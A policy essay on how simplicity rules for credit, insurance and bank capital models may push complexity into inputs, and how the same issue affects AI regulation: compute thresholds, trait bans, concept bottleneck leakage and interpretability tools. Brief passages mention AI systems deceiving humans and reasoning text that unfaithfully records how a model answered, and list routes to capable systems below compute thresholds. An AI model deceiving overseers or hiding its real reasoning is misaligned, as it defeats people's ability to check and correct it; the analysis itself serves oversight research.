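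A small accuracy gap can be worth money to a large lender. In FICO's test on card accounts, boosted trees had a KS statistic 1.1 points higher than the scorecards. Suppose 100,000 people apply, 5,000 of them would default, and either model would refuse 15% of the applicants who would repay. The trees would then catch 55 more defaulters (1.1% of 5,000). At a loss of $5,000 each, that would save $275,000. The lender might spend much of that on building and validating the more complex model. With two million applicants, the saving would be $5.5 million, and the same work would use up only a small share of it.

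The incentive also depends on what the rule limits. In Blattner and colleagues' credit card data, most of the simple model's loss of accuracy came from using only five variables, rather than from being linear. The regression on a single input, a commercial credit score, recovered about 43% of the loss. A rule that capped the number of inputs without controlling how lenders make them would therefore reward layering the most. None of the US or EU rules on credit models imposes such a cap, although the EBA advises banks against using too many inputs.

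### What lenders use openly

Many lenders tell their supervisors that they use complex models. Few would do so if the rules forced them to hide those models. The headline figures exaggerate how many lenders use them, however. For example, the EBA counted 54% of European banks as using AI in November 2024, but the accompanying *Special topic* lists regression analysis as an AI method, alongside decision trees and neural networks. A bank with an ordinary scorecard could therefore count as an AI user.

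The ECB's data suggest a much lower figure for the largest euro area banks: roughly one in seven used AI to score credit. The ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) reports that supervisors met 13 banks between May and August 2025, ten of which used AI for credit scoring. Those ten made up about 67% of the large banks that reported such systems in use, which implies a total of about 15 out of the 110 large banks covered by the ECB's survey data for 2024. This figure and the higher one come from different groups of banks and probably use different definitions of AI.

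The same calculation gives about 38 banks, or one in three, for fraud detection. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 13 banks mostly used tree-based models for both tasks, but used neural networks mainly to detect fraud. Neural networks are the least readable type of model, and these banks used them more in fraud detection, which can act as a pre-filter, than in credit scoring.

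Displacement would produce this pattern, but banks have other reasons to use complex models for fraud detection. They have to spot unusual behaviour in real time, and they reported fewer false alarms and smaller fraud losses with them. The AI Act's lighter treatment of fraud detection is unlikely to explain the difference, because banks were running these models before most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems began.

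The workshops offer some evidence that the need to explain decisions affects how banks arrange their models. The ECB found that banks tend to replace or complement their existing tools with AI, at least at first, and often run the two together. The banks see running both as extra assurance that they can explain decisions while improving accuracy. A bank that keeps an old scorecard beside a new tree-based model has a more complex pipeline, partly because it needs to explain its decisions. But these banks told their supervisor about the arrangement, which makes it poor evidence of concealment.

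Six of the nine banks that responded said they could fully explain their credit-scoring AI, and three said they could partially explain it, although the ECB found no common understanding of what "explainable" meant. All nine had developed their systems in-house, which counts against the idea that these banks buy complex scores mainly to avoid explaining them. But some in-house systems rely on outside data or risk engines, which could contain a vendor's model.

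The ECB chose the banks from those that had reported using AI and relied on what they said, so a lender that hid its complex models would not show up in this evidence. Singh and colleagues also warn against generalising from such a small sample. The workshops show that a large European bank can use machine learning openly, but they do not show that every bank feels free to do so.

FinRegLab and CFPB examiners have also found US lenders using complex models openly. Together with the European evidence, this undermines the claim that rules force lenders to move complexity out of the final model. Some lenders may still do so because a scorecard takes less work to validate and explain.

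Newer surveys do not show how common that is. The EBA's *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025) reports that 92% of EU banks use AI for some purpose, but gives no separate figure for credit scoring. The EBA's *Risk Assessment Questionnaire* (2026) asked 85 banks which AI techniques they use for each purpose and whether they built or bought them. It did not ask whether a technique makes the features or produces the final score. It also did not ask banks that could build a boosted-tree model why they still use a scorecard, and their answers would be the most useful evidence on whether the rules cause the layering.

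### Insurance regulators look behind the filed model

US insurers file their rates and rules with the states where they sell, so regulators often see a pricing model before companies use it. For car and home insurance, the model is commonly a generalised linear model, the family that includes logistic regression. An insurer can buy an input to the model from a vendor, just as a lender can buy a credit score. The regulator may then be able to read the insurer's equation but not know how the vendor produced that input.

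The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators coordinate, is trying to close this gap. Its working group on outside data and models wants regulators to be able to get information about what insurers buy (NAIC meeting materials, 2025). Regulators from Colorado, Florida, Iowa, Pennsylvania and Vermont wrote the first draft of a framework for all types of insurance (NAIC minutes, 2025).

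In the draft it released on 9 December, the NAIC (2025) concedes that states have only limited authority over vendors. The draft relies on registration, access for regulators and model filings that each state could choose to require. Vendors would have to register and document their models before insurers could use them, then confirm their compliance every year, according to Mondaq's *NAIC Fall Meeting Update*. Foley & Lardner's *NAIC Spring 2026 Meeting* (2026) reports that by March 2026 the working group was considering industry comments that might narrow the duty to register.

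A July draft from the NAIC (2026) deals with pricing and underwriting in property and casualty insurance, which includes car and home cover. Under the draft, regulators could obtain a vendor's bias tests, change logs and audit trails when they need them to evaluate an insurer's filing. They would also have a registry listing the vendors whose models or data insurers use in their state, and the insurers that had bought from each vendor.

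These drafts show that regulators who can read the final model still want to know more about its inputs, but not that the filing requirement led insurers to buy outside models. An insurer with few past claims, like a small lender with few past defaults, has reason to buy one anyway because it has little data of its own.

The registry could help answer the causal question because it would record part of what happens before the final model. Regulators could track the number of outside models behind each insurer's filing over time. If some states required vendors to file their models and others did not, regulators could also compare the same insurer's products across states. That comparison would test whether disclosure changes what insurers buy, not whether a simplicity rule does. Outside researchers might not be able to run it, because vendors' submissions to the registry would be confidential.

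The comparison with consumer credit is limited, because US lenders do not file their scorecards with a state for review before using them. An insurer that expects a regulator to read its pricing model has a stronger reason to keep it simple. If this review led insurers to move complexity into vendor models, any similar effect among US lenders would probably be smaller. The insurance evidence is more relevant to European banks, whose capital models need a supervisor's approval.

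### Banks' own risk estimates under Basel II

The causal evidence is much stronger for bank capital. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) studied how German banks responded when their own models began to determine their capital requirements. Basel II, an international agreement that took effect in Germany in 2007, gave banks two options. Under the standard approach, an ordinary unsecured business loan carried a fixed risk weight, however risky the bank thought the borrower was. Under the model-based approach, the capital requirement depended on the bank's own estimate of the borrower's probability of default, so a lower estimate meant the bank needed less capital.

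Of the 1,603 banks in the data, 45 chose the model-based approach, and they accounted for about half of the loans. They could not switch all their loans at once, because supervisors had to approve the models for each portfolio. For several years, the same bank therefore had some loans whose capital charge depended on its estimates and others whose charge did not, and it reported estimates for both.

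This created a useful comparison. Suppose a manufacturer borrows from two of these banks. The first has already moved its loan to the model-based approach, while the second is waiting for approval. Both banks estimate the chance that the same company will default within a year, so their answers should be similar. But only the first bank saves capital by reporting a lower number. Behn and colleagues estimated the difference with a regression of this form:

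ln(reported default probability) = firm-year effect + bank-year effect + δ × [loan is under the model-based approach] + loan characteristics

The firm-year effect removes anything that made a company riskier in a given year, and the bank-year effect removes a bank's general optimism or caution. δ then measures the effect of the rule. A δ of −0.25, for example, would mean that banks reported probabilities about 22% lower when their capital depended on those probabilities.

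The estimated reduction was 22% to 29%, which lowered capital requirements by 12.5% to 17.5% for a typical borrower. The raw averages for 2008 to 2012 point the same way:

| | Standard approach | Model-based approach |
|---|---|---|
| Average reported probability of default | 2.6% | 1.8% |
| Share that defaulted, lowest and highest year | 1.9% to 2.6% | 2.1% to 3.0% |
| Average interest rate | 7.9% | 8.8% |

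Banks reported lower risk for the model-based loans, but those loans defaulted more often. They also carried higher interest rates, which suggests banks knew the loans were riskier. If the rules had used actual default rates instead of the banks' estimates, the capital required for these loans would have been €34.7 billion (76%) higher.

One objection is that banks may have moved unusual portfolios first. But supervisors tended to approve the best models first, and the approved models were better at telling defaulters from other borrowers, which should have made their estimates more accurate. Behn and colleagues also compared loans within the model-based group and found more underestimation where banks had more to gain. Underestimation was greatest for low-risk borrowers, where a small cut in the estimate saves the most capital. Banks with less spare capital also reported lower default probabilities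 for the same company.

The banks do not seem to have simply marked down their old estimates, because an existing loan's reported probability of default did not change significantly when the loan moved to the new approach. But by 2010, banks had underestimated defaults by about one percentage point more on loans made in the year after the reform than on loans made in the year before. Behn and colleagues conclude that the rule made the models perform worse by changing banks' incentives. They say that the paper is not about explicit manipulation or fraud.

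A test of layering needs a rule change, a comparison group and a measure of how complex the pipeline is. The study has the first two, but it measures whether estimates were too low instead of complexity. It also covers only business loans, mostly of at least €1.5 million, which banks assess partly by judging things such as the quality of a company's management. A consumer lender has fewer ways to include such judgements in each estimate.

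The incentive differs too. Under Basel II, a lower risk estimate directly reduced the capital a bank had to hold. A consumer lender that underestimates risk in its lending decisions loses money by approving people who do not repay. Layering can benefit the lender by giving it better predictions from a pipeline that is easier to get approved. The size of the German effect is therefore no guide to the size of any effect on layering.

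Behn and colleagues see their results as support for simpler rules that give banks less discretion. But a simple rule differs from a rule that requires simple models. The standard approach was simple because the capital charge did not depend on the bank's model. A rule requiring logistic regression still lets banks choose the features, so they keep much of their discretion.

The finding that carries over best is that banks respond to a rule when supervisors cannot easily check the result. Behn and colleagues found weaker effects among companies with an external credit rating, which supervisors can compare with the bank's estimate, though only 0.1% of the companies had one. Supervisors of consumer credit can similarly check predicted risk against later defaults, but they have no benchmark for whether an engineered feature is needlessly complex.

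## Simplicity requirements for advanced AI systems

Neither EU nor US federal law requires developers of advanced AI to build models that a person can read. The closest rules and bills use proxies for simplicity. Some set a threshold for training computation, and one US bill would ban systems with certain traits. Researchers have proposed designs that people could read or verify.

A simplicity rule for the final credit model does not constrain the rest of the pipeline. Advanced AI raises the same problem because a trained model is usually one part of a product. The developer may connect the model to tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Many products also use retrieval, which looks up documents while the model works, and smaller helper models that plan, check or filter. The system can also use more computation at run time by reasoning for longer or attempting a problem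 many times.

### Thresholds for training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For language models, a common approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where tokens are the words and word fragments in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens needs about 10²⁵ operations, and so does a model with 10 billion parameters and 170 trillion tokens. The total therefore reveals little about how readable a model is. Legislators use it as a rough guide to what a model can do.

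The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer then has extra duties, such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents, but the Act does not limit the model's complexity. The developer can contest the presumption by showing that the model's capabilities do not pose such a risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission's guidelines include an annex on training compute (European Commission, 2025).

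The Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026 (Mayer Brown, *EU AI Act News*, 2026). Three weeks later, the EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests*.

Bertuzzi (2026) argues in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the threshold is already out of date. It dates from 2023, and in April 2026 observers expected tens of models to pass it within months. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), frontier training compute doubles roughly every six months. At that rate, a threshold that matched the largest models would be 64 times too low three years later. The same paper notes that no regulator has an independent technical way to check the compute developers report.

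In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but the order is no longer in force. A Senate bill, S. 2938, uses the same threshold to define the advanced systems that the government would test, according to the bill tracker Congress Docket. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on 29 September 2025, and LegisLetter's *S. 2938* shows no later action. It would mainly set up an evaluation programme. Under the text on Congress.wiki, the programme would also develop options for oversight, including potential nationalisation, but the bill does not prescribe a type of model.

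### What the thresholds leave out

These thresholds apply to the trained model, and *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) argues that they therefore miss capability that developers add later. A modest model can become a powerful agent when software calls it repeatedly, stores its notes and gives it tools. Ansari also cites earlier work on four ways to build a very capable model below a threshold: fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, expand a model, or use more computation at run time. As an illustration, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations might, with many attempts, complete a task that a model would need 10²⁶ training operations to complete in one pass.

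Helper models create a similar gap. Suppose a developer connects five models, each trained separately with 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Training them took 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations in total, but none of them reaches the threshold for the EU's presumption on its own.

Ansari is right that the numerical thresholds in the EU, US and UK do not cover computation at run time, but this is too strong as a description of EU law as a whole. The European Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk for other reasons, and its help desk for the Act explains that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. Tools can therefore bring a model under the stricter duties, but only if the Commission acts.

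One proposed repair is to count both kinds of computation. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests a weighted sum of logarithms:

score = a × log(training compute) + b × log(run-time compute)

If the measure weights training and run-time compute equally, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations that uses 100 times as much compute per answer gets the same score as one trained with 10²⁶. The paper calls the measure imperfect. It would also be hard to enforce because run-time compute, unlike training compute, can change with every user and question after training ends.

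Regulators could instead watch how people run the models. Ansari rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict models in use and finds that 15 already have a commercial technical basis. None of them is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. The ratings are mostly one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of the 20 and agreed exactly on five.

### A bill that lists forbidden traits

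The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would regulate systems based on what they can do as well as how much computation went into them. It would ban any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these characteristics include the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans, or modify the system's own functions.

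A separate part of the bill would pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more computing operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has set rules, after which companies would need a charter (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress soon (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Casar has since called for a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

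A ban on traits has an advantage over a compute threshold because it applies however the developer built the system. In this it resembles the outcome-based "effects test" that Regulation B used to contain. If regulators test the model and its tools together, moving a dangerous capability from the model into a tool would not help the developer avoid the ban.

The result still depends on whether the test covers the model alone or the model with its tools. A model that cannot run code cannot break into a computer, but the same model might do so once someone connects it to a terminal. The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, anticipated part of this problem. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include systems that "can easily be modified" to reach that level. The ban's scope would then depend on how much work counts as easy.

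The list of traits may also be too broad. Reason's opinion article *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the bill defines a precursor as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence. The sponsors have said that current models can automate AI research. If they are right, the bill would ban systems already in use, including ones that are simple by any structural measure.

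### Proposals for verifiable designs

Some researchers want developers to prove that a system is safe. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues describe a design with three parts. A world model predicts what the AI's actions would cause, and a specification sets out which results are acceptable. A verifier then checks that the AI, which may be a black box, meets the specification within the world model.

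This proposal explicitly moves the difficulty into the world model, which people would have to understand and check. For most real tasks, that model would be very large. If it leaves out how a chemical reacts with water, a dangerous plan can still have a valid proof of safety.

The table sets out what each rule or proposal covers and its status in December 2026.

| Rule or proposal | Status | What it regulates | What it leaves out |
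|---|---|---|---|
| EU presumption of systemic risk, 10²⁵ operations | In force | A trained model | Run-time compute and helper models; tools count only if the Commission designates the model |
| US Executive Order 14110, 10²⁶ operations | Revoked | A training run, and large computing clusters | Run-time compute and tools |
| S. 2938, 10²⁶ operations | In committee | A system, defined by its training compute | Strong systems built from smaller models |
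| Sanders–Casar pause, 10²⁵ operations | Introduced | A system, defined by its training compute | Strong systems built from smaller models |
| Sanders–Casar ban on traits | Introduced | Any system that shows a listed trait | Traits that appear only after someone adds tools, if testers omit them |
| Guaranteed safe AI | Research proposal | An AI's behaviour within a world model | Whatever the world model omits |

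### Concept bottleneck models

The closest technical parallel to a readable scorecard with complex inputs is the concept bottleneck model, which Koh, Nguyen and colleagues named in 2020. It makes a prediction in two steps:

ĉ = g(x), then ŷ = f(ĉ)

A neural network g predicts a list of human-named concepts ĉ from the raw input x. A simple model f then makes the final prediction ŷ from those predicted concepts alone. For a photograph of a bird, the concepts might be wing colour and beak shape, and the final prediction would be the species. A person can correct a concept that the network got wrong and see how the final prediction changes.

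This design goes further than the rules on credit models because every input to the final step must be a concept with a name people understand. That should rule out an input like z, the black-box output that a lender used as its only feature. In practice, though, the network can pass extra information through a concept with an ordinary name. Researchers call this **leakage**.

Suppose a lender trains such a model on bank statements, with "high card balances" as its only concept. Of 1,000 applicants with high balances, half have a steady income and default 10% of the time, while the other half have an irregular income and default 60% of the time.

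1. The network outputs a probability instead of a plain yes or no. It gives 0.85 to the applicants with a steady income and 0.95 to the others, because irregular deposits often appear alongside high balances in its training data.
2. A validator rounds both numbers to "yes" and finds that the network is right about every applicant.
3. The final model receives the unrounded numbers. It learns to predict a 10% risk for these applicants when the number is below 0.9 and 60% when it is above.
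4. The lender now appears to judge these people by their card balances, but the final model is separating them by income.

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as the accuracy a model gains over the best possible predictor that uses the true concepts:

leakage = max(model's accuracy − best accuracy from true concepts, 0)

The true concept is the same for all 1,000 applicants, of whom 35% default. Using that concept alone, the best prediction is that nobody defaults, which is right 65% of the time. With the leaked information, the model can instead predict that only the half with an irregular income will default. This is right for 60% of that half and 90% of the other, or 75% overall, so the leakage raises accuracy by 10 percentage points.

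A human correction can make such a model worse. Suppose a loan officer confirms that an applicant with a steady income has high balances and changes the high-balance score from 0.85 to 1. The correction is accurate, but the final model now treats the applicant as if their income were irregular, and the predicted risk rises from 10% to 60%. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* warns that corrections can reduce accuracy in this way.

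Accuracy can miss leakage that does not change the final yes-or-no prediction. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) therefore defines leakage about the task by comparing information:

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

Here I measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, C is the true concept, Ĉ is the network's version of it, and Y is the outcome. Among the 1,000 applicants, the true concept gives no information about default, while the unrounded numbers give about 0.21 bits.

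### Experiments that detected leakage

Mahinpei and colleagues gave an early demonstration of leakage in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). They trained a network to recognise two concepts in images of handwritten digits, whether the digit was a four and whether it was a five. They then used the two outputs to predict whether other digits were odd or even. The true answer to both concept questions was always no for these digits, so a final model without leakage would be right half the time. The actual model was right about 69% of the time. The network had learned its concepts without seeing the odd-or-even labels, so its training did not reward it for encoding that information in its outputs.

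*Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs. Its first measure is how much more information each predicted concept contains about the label than the true concept does. Its second is how much more information the predicted concepts in a pair contain about each other than the true concepts do. A score of zero on either measure means the predicted concepts contain no extra information.

| Design | Leakage about the label | Leakage between concepts |
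|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck (CBM) | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| Concept embedding model (CEM) | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| Probabilistic model (ProbCBM) | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| Energy-based model (ECBM) | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

The figures come from a single training run of each design, so small differences mean little. The energy-based model's near-zero scores are also misleading. It predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts, so little information needs to pass through them. A regulator who tested only the concepts would rate this model highest, even though it relies on them least.

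*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a harsher test, which shuffles the concept labels among the training images and then retrains the model. The shuffled labels keep their frequencies and still occur in the same combinations, but they carry no information about the image or the answer. A model that still predicts well must be getting its information some other way. The label-free concept bottleneck, an existing design, leaked strongly because its final step used the exact strength of each concept to predict the answer. The paper's own design showed no sign of leakage in this test or in a second one that replaced the predicted concepts with true ones.

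### Repairs and their price

The simplest fix is to round each concept to yes or no before the final step. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) discusses these "hard" concept models, along with methods that train the network to keep only the information each concept needs. In the lending example, rounding removes the leak but lowers accuracy from 75% to 65%.

Rounding concepts to yes or no may not prevent leakage when there are many of them. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have more than a million possible combinations, so a network's mistakes could encode extra information that the final model learns to use. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* proposes limiting which concepts may influence each other and which may influence the answer. Its experiments suggest that this reduces leakage, but someone has to know the right connections in advance.

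*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (November 2026) models how concepts occur together rather than assuming they are independent. This could have opened a new route for leakage, so the researchers ran two tests for it. Neither found any, which is encouraging, but the result covers only leaks that those tests can detect.

Other designers add a bypass to restore the accuracy lost when a model can use only its concepts, a loss that can be large according to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*. The final model then becomes f(ĉ, ψ(x)), where ψ(x) is an unrestricted summary of the raw input. The concepts remain visible, but the bypass can carry any information about the input, much like the fifteenth feature that turned an ordinary-looking scorecard into an exact copy of a black box.

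The underlying problem is often an incomplete list of concepts. If the lender added "irregular income" to its list, the final model could use it openly, and the hidden version would help it less. That is feasible for a loan, but nobody has a complete list of the concepts a general-purpose language model needs.

### Readable stand-ins for language models

Researchers can instead train a language model as usual and look for its concepts afterwards. While a model works, each layer represents the text as a long list of numbers. A **sparse dictionary**, which researchers usually build with a small network called a sparse autoencoder, rewrites that list as a sum of a few features from a very large set:

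x = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + e

Each d is a direction in the learned dictionary, each f is the strength of that feature, b is a constant, and e is the remainder the dictionary doesn't capture. Most strengths are zero for any given word, so a person has relatively few features to examine.

The remainder that a dictionary leaves unexplained can be large. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) that their dictionaries, the largest with 34 million features, explained at least 65% of the variation in one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) replaced internal numbers in GPT-4 with a dictionary's approximation of them. The model then predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the compute, which shows that the remainder was useful for prediction.

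An **attribution graph** links such features across layers to show how a model reached one answer. A model asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas might activate a feature for Texas, which helps activate one for Austin. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic built these graphs by replacing parts of a model with more readable ones. Their best replacement chose the same next word as the original model only about half the time. They then added error terms for each prompt so that its graph matched the original model exactly. In a companion paper, they reported that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

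These error terms resemble the lender's fifteenth feature, but they are less misleading because Anthropic's researchers label them as unexplained and the graph does not make the model's decisions. Still, a law that accepted such a graph as proof of interpretability would need to limit the size of the error terms.

A **weight-sparse transformer** is more readable from the start than an ordinary one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI forced nearly all of a small language model's connections to zero during training. They looked for the smallest part of the model that could do a simple task, such as closing a Python string with the right kind of quotation mark. These parts were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

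The more readable models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models to reach the same capability. A developer that spent 10²⁵ operations on a readable model would get roughly what an ordinary model achieves with 10²² to 10²³. The readable model would also meet the EU's presumption of systemic risk, while the equally capable ordinary model would not. Unless the developer successfully contested the presumption, a compute threshold would penalise the design that is easier to inspect.

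### Where the comparison with credit holds, and where it fails

The comparison between credit and AI is strongest for the rules themselves. A lender with a short scorecard can buy a complex score, and a developer with a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations can add tools, helpers and run-time computation. Both comply with the text of a rule that covers only one part of the system.

The evidence that rules cause complexity to move is no better for AI than for credit. Developers add tools and run-time computation because these improve their products, and would do so without any threshold. If tens of models were about to exceed the EU's threshold, many developers were evidently not designing around it.

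Credit data is much easier to describe than the input to a language model. A credit file contains named variables that a regulator can use for a targeted audit, while the model's raw input is text, and a single word fragment rarely means much alone. Limiting how many raw fields each feature may use would make little sense for a language model, because an internal feature can depend on all the text the model has processed so far.

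Credit models and large AI models also differ in who creates the features. A supervisor could ask BBVA's analysts which variables they tried and why. A large model learns its own features, so complexity can move without anyone deciding to move it. In the digit experiment, nobody designed the network to record whether a number was odd, but the final model extracted that information anyway.

A ban on black-box features works on a lender partly because an employee would have to break it knowingly, but an AI developer could break the same rule without knowing it and have no record of a decision in its internal documents. Regulators would therefore need to test the finished model, for example by replacing its predicted concepts with true ones. They also could not treat hidden complexity as evidence that the developer had concealed it deliberately.

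Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but training can make that text a less faithful record of how the model reached its answer.

A bank that uses a language model to summarise an applicant's statements faces both kinds of problem, and the 2026 US guidance on model risk excludes that step. But the bank learns within a few years which borrowers defaulted, so it can check whether the summaries helped. Regulators of advanced AI have no similar record of the disasters that the bills aim to prevent, and they can't wait for enough disasters to test whether a readable model is also safe.
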